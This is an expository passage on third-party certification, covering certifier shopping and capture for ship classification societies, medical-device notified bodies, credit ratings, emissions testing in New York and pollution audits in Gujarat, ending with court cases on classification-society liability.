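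The five-year cycles also cover different things. A classification society's surveyors return to the same ship and examine it more closely as it ages, while a notified body returns to the factory and the technical file. It cannot inspect hip implants already in patients, so it depends on surgeons and patients to report failures and on the manufacturer to pass those reports on.

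## Certifier shopping

Shipowners and device manufacturers choose their own certifiers, so they can shop for a more lenient one. Clients also change certifiers for better reasons. Some think the first certifier made a mistake and want a second opinion from one that is just as strict. Others want faster or cheaper work, since even a manufacturer with a good device loses a year of sales if its review takes an extra year. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart, because they see only that a client left one certifier and got a certificate from another. A certifier that is cheap because it employs few specialists will probably miss more faults, so a client who only wanted a low price may get leniency as well.

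### How honest errors add up

Shopping can let unsafe products through even if every certifier is conscientious and every manufacturer believes its product is safe. Suppose that each certifier independently has a probability q of mistakenly passing an unsafe product, and that the manufacturer applies to one certifier after another until one passes it. With n certifiers to try, the probability that at least one passes the product is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.1, that probability is 10% with one certifier, 19% with two and 41% with five.

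This formula assumes that the certifiers' errors are independent. In practice, their errors overlap because they read the same technical file, apply the same standards and may rely on the same laboratory results. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%, so the true figure should lie between 10% and 41%. The calculation also assumes that the manufacturer can afford five assessments and that later certifiers do not know about earlier refusals.

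Second opinions help the makers of safe products too. Suppose certifiers also wrongly refuse 10% of safe products, and 10 out of every 100 products are unsafe. If each manufacturer gets one attempt, certifiers pass 81 safe products and one unsafe one. If each gets up to five attempts, certifiers pass nearly all 90 safe products but also about four unsafe ones. The unsafe share of certified products rises from 1.2% to 4.4%. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the products do, so patients might accept it for wheelchairs but not for heart valves.

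### Complexity and reputation

Credit ratings have a similar problem. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a model in which every rating agency is honest. The issuer of a security can obtain private ratings from up to two agencies and choose which to publish. Each rating equals the security's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The issuer can raise the price investors will pay either by publishing both ratings, which makes investors more certain of the value, or by hiding the lower one, which makes the security look better.

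An issuer gains more by hiding a rating when the agencies disagree more. With normally distributed errors, the higher of two ratings exceeds the true value by an average of about 0.56 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, that is about one point if the errors have a standard deviation of two points, but 11 points if they have one of 20. Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one whose ratings contain more error, so in their model complexity makes shopping profitable. Investors ignore ratings that are extremely unreliable, and issuers then stop buying them. Below that limit, an issuer may even gain by making a security more complex, because its ratings will vary more and it can choose among them. Adding agencies leaves the bias the same or makes it worse.

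Skreta and Veldkamp offered this as a possible explanation for the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Sales of one complex type of security had grown from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. They acknowledged that bad luck could also explain the inaccurate ratings. Their result depends on investors not suspecting that issuers hide ratings. If investors treated a missing rating as bad news, issuers would have to publish all their ratings.

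Product certification is in one respect more exposed to shopping than credit rating. A second good rating can raise a security's price, but a second certificate does little for a device manufacturer, because the law requires only one. Complexity probably encourages shopping for certifiers too. Two surveyors who measure the same steel plate will get nearly the same thickness, but two specialists who read the clinical evidence for a new implant may honestly disagree about whether it is safe, which gives its manufacturer more reason to try another certifier.

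*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models the choice of certifier as a trade-off. A strict certifier is more likely to refuse a product or demand changes, but its approval persuades more users to adopt the product or pay more for it. Owners of attractive products need less of this persuasion, so they can use a more lenient certifier and make fewer concessions to users. A manufacturer that picks a lenient certifier is therefore not necessarily hiding a bad product.

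The trade-off restrains shopping only if users can tell certifiers apart. Charterers and insurers can look up which society classed a ship, and port authorities publish detention rates for each society. The CE mark on a hip implant identifies the notified body only by a four-digit number, which few patients could interpret. Lerner and Tirole also concluded that regulation cannot improve on private choices in some cases, but in their model users decide for themselves whether to adopt the product, whereas people living on a coast where a tanker might break up have no such choice.

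### Ships that change class

Port state control officers decide which ships to inspect partly by flag and classification society, so an owner may be able to avoid inspections by changing one or both. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, tested this with six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. They used a bivariate probit model, which jointly estimated the probabilities of a change of flag and a change of class. This suits the problem because one unrecorded event, such as the sale of the ship, could cause both changes.

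They found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and class, and so were ships that had changed before. Owners escaping strict surveyors would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit too. Owners may sell worn-out ships to buyers who already use another society for their fleet. A society may also push out a ship it no longer wants to be associated with. The correlation does not show that the new societies were more lenient, or that the ships became less safe after the change.

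Cariou and Wolff's hypothesis also concerns owners who want to avoid port inspections, whereas the motive that matters most for safety is avoiding repairs. Port officers use a society's record to select ships for inspection, so an owner who wants fewer inspections should choose a society with a good record. A lenient society, which would suit an owner who wants to avoid repairs, is likely to have a worse one. Evidence that owners change class to avoid inspections would therefore be little help in judging whether they do it to avoid repairs.

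Owners have reason to consider a society's record. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) analysed 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region and found that the recognised organisation contributed 31% to explaining detentions, second only to the ship's age at 40%.

A change of class can be a useful warning even when nobody knows the reason for it. Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, studied 183,000 port inspections and 11,000 accidents. She concluded that authorities could choose ships for inspection better if they also considered changes of class, withdrawals of class and changes of ownership.

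### Repairs that follow the ship

The big societies have agreed on a procedure to stop owners from escaping repairs by switching societies. Under IACS's *PR1A* (2021), the society the owner wants to join (the "gaining" society) asks the one the owner is leaving (the "losing" society) for the ship's current survey status. Any survey or condition of class that is past its deadline when the losing society receives this request counts as overdue. IACS revised the procedure in November 2024, according to its list *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025).

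The gaining society may accept the ship only after the owner has completed all overdue work, either through the losing society or as that society specified. IMO's *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters* give flag states the same rule for recognised organisations, and EU law imposes it on the societies the Commission recognises. For ships aged 15 or more, the losing society must itself confirm that the owner has completed the overdue work, according to Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class*. The owner of a 16-year-old tanker with an overdue steel repair must therefore satisfy the losing society's surveyors before the ship can transfer.

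An owner who expects a strict survey to find problems could still switch societies before it takes place. To limit this, the gaining society must survey the ship before accepting it, and older ships face a more demanding survey.

| Age of ship | What the gaining society examines |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 years | A representative number of ballast spaces, in addition to the basic survey |
| 10 to 20 years | A representative number of cargo and ballast spaces, in addition to the basic survey |
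| 15 years or more, for tankers and bulk carriers | A full renewal or intermediate survey, whichever is due next, including dry-docking |
| 20 years or more | A full renewal survey, including dry-docking |

These rules make it hard for an owner to escape a repair that a society has already demanded, but they do less about differences in judgement between societies. When the gaining society surveys the 16-year-old tanker, its surveyor decides whether newly discovered corrosion needs repair at once or can wait. If the gaining society is more lenient, the owner benefits at that survey and at every later one.

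The procedure is also limited because IACS can bind only its members. Under the Croatian Register of Shipping's *Transfer of class requirements*, a ship arriving from a society outside IACS goes through a different procedure. An owner can also leave IACS for one of the dozens of smaller organisations that offer classification, some of which may not ask about unfinished repairs. Flag states could refuse to authorise such organisations, but some do not.

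### Leaving certification altogether

Rules on transfers can only restrain owners who still want a recognised certificate. Some owners in the "shadow fleet" do without one. This fleet consists mostly of ageing tankers that carry oil from sanctioned countries, chiefly Russia, Iran and Venezuela. It carries nearly 70% of Russia's seaborne crude, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

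Lloyd's List's *Subterfuge shipping investigation* reported that within a year, classification societies had quietly dropped many of the tankers carrying Iranian and Venezuelan crude from class, and that the tankers kept sailing. A society has good legal and commercial reasons to drop such a ship, but its surveyors then stop inspecting it.

Flag registries have come under similar pressure. Panama and other cooperative registries removed hundreds of sanctioned ships, which RUSI says led to a sharp rise in false flagging. A ship flies a false flag when it claims a registration that the country never granted or no longer recognises. Such a ship is legally stateless, so it has no flag state to authorise a society to certify it.

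The best available count comes from an early 2026 note by the IMO's secretariat, which is summarised in AIS Vessel Tracker's *IMO Identifies 529 Vessels Flying False Flags as Registry Fraud Surges*. The note listed 529 falsely flagged ships in the IMO's database. No recognised classification society covered 356 of them, or about two-thirds. The list does not measure the size of the shadow fleet, because it includes container ships and small cargo vessels as well as tankers, and many shadow tankers fly real flags. It also excludes false flags that nobody has reported.

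Owners who cannot get genuine documents can obtain convincing imitations. *Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion*, by the cyber-threat research company Recorded Future, describes websites that impersonate ship registries, training centres, insurers and classification societies. One site had a tool that filled in seafarers' certificates from an online form and added a QR code to each. The code linked to a copy of the certificate on the same fake site, so the document would appear genuine to an inspector who scanned it. Investigators found more than 30 of these certificates, for crews linked to ships under sanctions.

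Recorded Future also judged two classification societies, Med Lloyd Classification Society and Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping, likely to be fraudulent. In December 2024, officials in the Chinese port of Zhoushan inspected and detained the *Serano II*, a ship with certificates from Med Lloyd. They blamed Med Lloyd for issuing statutory certificates arbitrarily. Port authorities in China and Singapore detained at least five other ships that had named Med Lloyd as their society.

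Forgery explains only part of these cases. Recorded Future found Med Lloyd listed as a recognised organisation on the Gambia's genuine maritime website as well as on a fake one for Benin. If a real flag state authorises a body that does no serious surveys, that body's certificates may be formally valid but worthless, and a shipowner has no need to forge one.

Most of these owners are trying to evade sanctions, not strict surveyors, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what ordinary owners would do if surveys became tougher. It does show that the effect of a compulsory certificate depends on ports, insurers and charterers turning away ships that lack one. Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have each boarded and detained at least one shadow-fleet ship. Partly in response, some owners moved their tankers to the Russian flag from late 2025, although RUSI notes that the trend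 soon slowed. A tanker under the Russian flag is no longer stateless, but Russia is responsible for checking its safety.

### Two undercover tests of notified bodies

For medical devices, the best-known evidence of leniency comes from journalists who posed as manufacturers. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, invented a Chinese company and a metal-on-metal hip implant. They based the design on a real implant that its maker had recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. They approached notified bodies in several countries, and a Czech one that reviewed the design file was willing to approve the implant. The reporters could not obtain a certificate because the company had no factory to audit.

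Two years later, the Dutch television programme *Radar* tried a cruder test. Its makers took a net of the kind that holds mandarins in a supermarket and wrote a technical file presenting it as a mesh that surgeons implant to support pelvic organs that have slipped out of place. They then looked for a notified body to certify it and found some that were willing to proceed.

Neither test shows how common such leniency was, because the journalists approached only some of the notified bodies and were looking for weak ones. But a dishonest manufacturer would search in the same way and would need approval from only one body, so the fruit net could still have reached patients even if most notified bodies had rejected it immediately.

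It is less clear from the tests why the certifiers were so accommodating. A body might knowingly approve a weak file to win a client, or it might lack the expertise to notice the weakness. Both tests took place under the older directives, before the MDR introduced stricter appointment rules and independent expert panels for many high-risk implants. They are therefore better evidence of why the EU changed its rules than of how notified bodies behave now.

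### Disclosing refusals

The MDR allows a manufacturer to try again after a refusal, but it makes the attempt harder to hide by banning parallel applications and requiring the manufacturer to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. Without the ban, a manufacturer could apply to five notified bodies at once and accept the first approval before any of the others had refused. If it did not have to disclose withdrawals, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw and start again with a clean record. The notified body must also report the withdrawal to the other bodies through an EU database, so the system does not rely only on the manufacturer's honesty.

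A refusal is evidence that a product is unsafe. In the earlier example, with 10 unsafe products in every 100 and a 10% error rate in both directions, the first certifier refuses nine unsafe products and nine safe ones. Half of the refused products are unsafe, compared with a tenth of all products. A second certifier has good reason to examine a refused product much more closely, but it would treat the product like any other if it didn't know about the refusal. Even when the refusal is disclosed, the second certifier still makes its own decision, and it could gain a client by disagreeing with the first.

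The rule for notified bodies is weaker than the rule for ships. A classification society that takes over a ship must make sure the owner completes the repairs the previous society demanded, whereas a second notified body only has to consider the first one's refusal. The rules differ because overdue steelwork is a specific task that the owner can finish, while a refusal is a judgement about evidence, and the first notified body may have been wrong.

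Skreta and Veldkamp point out two ways around compulsory disclosure of credit ratings. An issuer can get what amounts to a rating in the form of informal advice, or it can restructure a security slightly so that the old rating no longer applies. Device manufacturers may have similar options. A manufacturer that consults a notified body informally before applying has no refusal to report. One that modifies its implant after a refusal can argue that the new version is a different device. Sometimes that argument is right, because the modification may have fixed the problem.

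Certifiers are unlikely to publish rejections unless the law requires it. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole explain in *Fear of Rejection?* (2013) that clients prefer certifiers that keep rejections secret, because a known rejection carries a stigma. In their model, applicants try a demanding certifier first and move to an easier one if it rejects them. Buyers then suspect that anything with the easier certificate has already failed elsewhere. This makes the easier certificate less valuable, which gives applicants more reason to start with the demanding certifier.

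Farhi and colleagues also find that compulsory transparency benefits sellers as a group and leaves buyers less well informed about quality. One likely reason is that sellers who fear a public rejection go straight to the easier certifier, so fewer products face the harder test. This is a serious objection to publishing every refusal, but it has less force against the MDR's duty to tell the next notified body, which does not carry the same public stigma for the manufacturer. The model also assumes that even the easiest certifier always catches a terrible product. The fruit net suggests that notified bodies have not always done so.

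### The case for letting clients choose

Defenders of choice can reply that clients often use it to find a better certifier. A notified body may be authorised for joint implants and still know less about a new bearing material than one that has assessed ten implants that use it. A shipowner may want a society with long experience of gas carriers. If a government assigned the certifiers, a manufacturer with a slow or inexpert one could not switch, and patients would wait longer for good devices. The EU's new maximum assessment times should make speed a less important reason for choosing a notified body.

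Classification societies compete openly on service. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Transfer of Classification* offers owners a dedicated project team, a single point of contact and minimal disruption to the ship's work. A society can provide all of this without surveying leniently. Owners also have good reason to value a society that can send a surveyor promptly to a distant port, because their ships earn money every day they sail.

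Large clients also need a certificate that banks, insurers and charterers respect. If most owners mainly wanted leniency, the societies outside IACS would probably class much more than their small share of the world's tonnage. Tonnage is limited evidence, however, because it gives most weight to big ships with demanding customers. It also doesn't measure competition between IACS members, where an owner can look for an easier surveyor without giving up a respected certificate.

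Having only one certifier would end shopping, but Skreta and Veldkamp note that a regulated monopoly in credit ratings would have little incentive to produce reliable ones. They also consider having investors pay for ratings. This would remove the bias in their model, but each investor might wait for someone else to pay. The underwriters who ran the first Lloyd's register faced a similar problem, so they penalised subscribers who showed the book to outsiders.

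The argument from reputation is weakest where the client's customers do not care who the certifier is. The owner of a 25-year-old cargo ship carrying scrap between small ports may never meet a charterer who asks which society certified it. A more respected certificate brings such an owner little extra business, and a stricter survey could cost more than the ship is worth.

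## Capture of certifiers and of the rules they apply

Taking away clients' choice of certifier would stop them from shopping for a lenient one, but it would not prevent capture, because a certifier can come to serve an industry even when its clients cannot go elsewhere. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 27 US states that license many private firms to inspect vehicles, 11 that run the stations themselves and one that licenses a single private monopoly. Drivers in the monopoly state cannot choose another inspector, but the monopoly might still be lenient with a taxi company that buys other services from it. Car dealers might help write the test rules, and the officials who supervise the monopoly might know little about testing except what it tells them.

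### When strictness pays

Suppose a certifier can keep a client by passing a product that it ought to refuse. It has a financial reason to stay strict if

p × L > G

where p is the probability that the leniency comes to light, L is the future business the certifier would then lose, and G is the future business it keeps by pleasing the client.

Suppose that a certifier earns €10 million a year, looks five years ahead, and would lose its licence and all its business if it were exposed. It then has €50 million of business to lose.

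| | 200 equal clients | One client that pays 40% of all fees |
|---|---|---|
| Five years' fees from the client (G) | €250,000 | €20 million |
| Business lost on exposure (L) | €50 million | €50 million |
| Probability of exposure above which strictness pays | 0.5% | 40% |

In this simple case, the probability of being caught that would deter the certifier from giving in equals the client's share of the certifier's revenue. If exposure would cost the certifier only a tenth of its business, the figure for a small client rises to 5%. The certifier would then gain by giving in to the dominant client even if it were sure to be caught, because it would lose €5 million but keep €20 million. The IMO's rule against depending on a single enterprise is aimed at clients like this one.

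Credit ratings provide some evidence that the amount of business at stake matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

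Having many small clients protects a certifier's independence less well than the table suggests. The formula treats each client separately, but clients talk to each other. If they learn that a certifier is lenient and the authorities don't, leniency attracts new clients as well as keeping the existing one. The figures also describe the certifier as a whole, but a classification society with thousands of clients may have a local office that gets most of its work from one shipyard. The manager of that office may see the choice much as the certifier in the right-hand column does.

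### Advice and repairs

Selling advice alongside certification increases what a certifier can lose by upsetting a client. If the certifier with 200 equal clients also sold one of them €950,000 of advice a year, that client's share of its revenue would rise from 0.5% to about 9%. It would then take a higher probability of exposure to keep the certifier strict. Even apart from fees, an engineer who has told a manufacturer how to design a safety feature will find it awkward to report later that the feature is inadequate.

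The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) bars notified bodies from advising manufacturers on the devices they assess. US law similarly restricts which other services a company's financial auditor may sell to it. A ban on advice removes the extra income, but the certifier still wants to keep earning certification fees from the client. When Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted the law to make companies change auditors periodically as well, but Congress did not require this.

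Many garages that test vehicle emissions also repair cars, and the repairs are worth far more to them than the tests. In New York State, the government fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needs over $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, on which a garage typically makes a gross margin of 50%. A failed test can bring in repair work straight away, but the driver can have the car repaired and retested elsewhere. The paper also found that drivers who failed a test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

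The risk of punishment was modest. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on testing stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. So although each driver is a small client, G is large compared with the test fee, and a garage may have reason to pass a car that should fail.

### Rival garages in New York

To test whether nearby competitors make garages more lenient, Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After allowing for the model, age and mileage of each car, the neighbourhood and the year, they found that each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase amounts to a little over one in every hundred failures. They estimated that competition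 led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

Cars in busy districts might be in better condition in ways the data did not capture. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases where competition should not matter. Some stations, such as those of police departments and universities, test only their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Nearby competitors did not raise these stations' pass rates, and they made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often.

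Another comparison was between older cars and newer ones, which were harder to cheat with. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, but the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Stations in their first year of business, which needed to win customers, responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones.

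Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot definitively call the relationship causal, partly because garages choose where to open. Still, an alternative explanation would have to account for all these comparisons, and cleaner cars in busy districts would not account for them all.

Competition does not always have this effect. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small firms need not be prone to misconduct, for instance if firms respond to new rivals by specialising. The effect probably depends on what customers want. A driver with a faulty car benefits from a false pass, whereas few customers want a manufacturer to injure its workers. Certification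 is closer to the garage case, because the paying client wants a certificate.

### The Gujarat experiment

While New York's drivers chose their testers throughout, Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when someone other than the inspected business chooses and pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor each year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator.

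The system had strict formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

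The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on auditors | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
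| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings |

Late in the second year, the colleges also made repeat readings, or "back-checks", at a sample of factories in the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

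The back-checks also helped to show whether the auditors or the rule had been captured. Readings that cluster just below a limit could mean that officials had set the limit where factories could just meet it. But most of these factories were over the limit for particles, so the problem was the auditors' inaccurate reports.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some continued, as 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging because some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial, whatever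 the rules.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of the overall difference, and capping the extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings that met the limits hardly changed.

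More truthful audits changed behaviour where factories were likely to be punished. The dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions in pollution, and the regulator punished them far more often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### What the experiment cannot separate

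Every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment, a higher flat fee and back-checks at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. That suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the researchers had no randomized comparison group for the bonus.

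Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or return some of it to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional back-checks. An assigned auditor paid too little to take measurements would have reason to invent them. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it. A government that copied only the central payment could not count on the same results.

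The package cost more than the old system, but its benefits probably exceeded its costs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. The benefit figure relies on uncertain estimates of the damage pollution does, and the cost figure leaves out some of what factories spent on cleaning up.

Both the Gujarat and New York results concern quick, routine measurements. In Gujarat the typical back-check came ten days after the audit and used the same methods, so a large difference was good evidence of a false report. Back-checks could work similarly for the thickness of a ship's steel, but less well for a notified body's review of clinical evidence, where a different conclusion need not mean that the first reviewer was careless or dishonest. Paying a reviewer for accuracy would be harder still if the right answer emerged only after patients had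 lived with an implant for ten years.

Random assignment would also waste more knowledge in these markets, because a notified body that knows a manufacturer's products can review the next one faster. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They also note that certifiers may have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with only a few large ones, though they doubt that this is enough without public oversight. Their experiment lasted only two years, and the effects may weaken over time if auditors and back-checkers who meet repeatedly begin to collude.

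### Influence over the rules

A back-check can reveal that a certifier ignored a rule, but not that the rule is too weak. If Gujarat had doubled its pollution limits, many more factories would have passed an honest audit. Anyone who wants easier certificates may therefore gain more by influencing the rules than by pressuring the certifier.

Industry has many legitimate opportunities to shape the rules that certifiers apply. Classification societies write class rules for the shipowners and shipyards that pay them, and through IACS they advise the IMO on international rules. Manufacturers' engineers help write the EU's harmonised standards. Excluding these engineers would be unwise, because they often know best how a material fails or what a test can detect. But a medical device manufacturer has more money and more reason than patients do to send an expert to years of committee meetings, so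 a standard may suit the manufacturer even if no one acts dishonestly.

A standard can even determine whether a certifier examines a product. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a company selling a biometric system covered by the EU's AI Act may generally assess the system itself if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The companies that help write those standards therefore have an interest in how demanding the standards are and how soon they are ready.

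### The competition case against IACS

Certifiers can also use the rules against one another. IACS has to exclude poor societies so that insurers can rely on membership, but it could use the same power to exclude good ones. In a preliminary assessment in May 2009, the European Commission raised the concern that IACS might have prevented other societies from joining, from taking part in its technical working groups and from seeing the background documents to its technical resolutions (*Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market*, 2009).

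IACS disagreed with the assessment but proposed five-year commitments, according to a European Commission notice (2009). The Commission made them legally binding that October. It did not decide whether IACS had broken competition law, but if IACS broke the commitments, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its turnover without proving any other violation. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* sets out the commitments.

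| Concern | What IACS promised | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A single class of membership, ten published criteria and appeals to an independent board | A new member normally has no vote until it has contributed staff to the technical work for three years |
| Working groups | Outside societies may join, with the same information and the same chance to speak | Only members can adopt a proposal |
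| Documents | Outsiders get resolutions and background documents when members do, and may use them in their own rules free of charge | IACS accepts no liability for errors in them |

Most of the IACS membership criteria, such as employing enough surveyors and being independent of shipowners, are obviously connected with safety. It is harder to judge the requirement that a member be able to develop its own full set of class rules and help IACS write common ones. A small society that surveyed ships carefully under rules bought from another society could join the discussions but could not become a member. Writing rules probably makes a society better at applying them, but the requirement also protects the large societies from smaller competitors.

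The commitments also required accredited outside bodies to take over the auditing of IACS's members by 2011. Previously, IACS's own auditors had assessed the members, and the chair of its council, on which the members sit, had signed the statements of compliance. The change stopped the societies from vouching for one another, but each society could choose its own auditor, much as a shipowner chooses a society. IACS promised procedures to make the auditors apply the same minimum requirements.

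IACS has always maintained that cooperation among its members serves maritime safety, as Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009) reported. The case does not contradict this, because it concerned access to IACS, not the strictness of its rules. An association can set good standards and still exclude competitors who would meet them. Wider access also carries a risk, because insurers and charterers would learn less from a society's membership if IACS admitted weaker societies.

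### Relying on the certifier's knowledge

A government that delegates certification because the certifier knows more may struggle to judge the certifier's work. A flag state with experienced engineers can replace an IACS interpretation of a convention with its own instructions, but a state without them will generally use the IACS interpretation by default. That interpretation may be sound, and relying on it is not evidence of capture. But if it favoured shipowners, the state's officials might not notice.

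Officials at Gujarat's regulator suspected that audits were wrong but didn't know which ones, and they gave most reports only a cursory review. Industry then asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but lost. The back-checks showed the regulator which audits were wrong without requiring it to take every measurement itself. Engineering colleges carried them out. Colleges of this kind also audited the most polluting factories in the state, but the rules barred them from auditing the factories in the experiment, so they had no clients there to lose.

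## Liability of classification societies

When a ship sinks with a valid class certificate, people who lost money or relatives may seek damages from the society that issued it, but their chances of success depend heavily on who they are.

| Claimant | Usual basis of the claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | Its contract with the society | The owner is responsible for the ship's condition, and the contract may cap damages |
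| Cargo owner or buyer | Tort | The society may owe them no duty of care, meaning no legal obligation to be careful on their behalf |
| Coastal state | Tort | The same, and proof of serious fault |
| Passengers, crew and their relatives | Tort | The society may claim the flag state's immunity |
| Flag state | Its agreement with the society | A court or arbitrator must usually have held the state liable first |

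### Shipowners

In June 1984, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) certified the *Sundancer*, a car ferry that its owner had converted into a cruise ship. Later that month, the ship hit a rock off British Columbia. It could survive the flooding of any two of its 13 watertight compartments, and only two flooded at first. But water spread through two holes in a bulkhead and through waste pipes that lacked valves, defects that ABS had not reported. The ship sank at a nearby pier, and nobody died.

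In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected a shipowner's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) for $264 million, including punitive damages. ABS had issued the ship's statutory certificates for the Bahamas, whose law gave the government's agents immunity for anything they did in good faith. That immunity did not cover the class certificate, but the court held that the certificate did not guarantee to the owner that the ship was sound. The owner had controlled the ship's conversion and was responsible for the result. The judges compared the owner to a driver who causes an accident and then sues the licensing office for issuing the licence. They also thought that neither side could have intended ABS's $85,000 fee to cover such a large risk.

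The comparison works well for defects that an owner creates or knows about. It is less convincing for hidden defects, because the owner pays a society partly to find them.

Societies also protect themselves by contract, typically with a clause that limits damages to a fixed sum or a multiple of the fee. A limit of ten times the fee would have reduced the *Sundancer* claim to $850,000. Such a clause binds the owner who signed it but generally not cargo owners or passengers.

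### Cargo owners

In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a bulk carrier taking lead and zinc from South America to Europe, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected because this meant unloading the cargo. They made temporary repairs instead, and the surveyor let the ship sail. The new welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank within a week.

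The cargo was worth over $6 million, but the shipowners paid only about $500,000 because international rules let them limit their liability according to the ship's tonnage. The cargo owners sued NKK for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by four to one that NKK owed them no duty of care, even assuming that its surveyor's carelessness had sunk the ship. English law imposes such a duty only if the harm was foreseeable, the parties' relationship was close enough, and a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". The claim failed because the majority held that the third condition was not met.

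Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, pointed out that shipowners and cargo owners already divide the risk under international rules and buy insurance accordingly. If cargo owners could sue the society, it would pass the cost on to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of the limit on their liability. NKK was a non-profit body working for safety at sea, and Lord Steyn feared that lawsuits would make it defensive. A duty of care could extend to all of its surveys, about 14,500 a year.

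Lord Lloyd dissented. The surveyor knew that the cargo was on board and that the ship would almost certainly sail with his approval. There was no evidence about the cost of insurance, so he called the prediction that shipowners would end up paying it "mere guess work". Competition between societies might stop them from passing the cost on.

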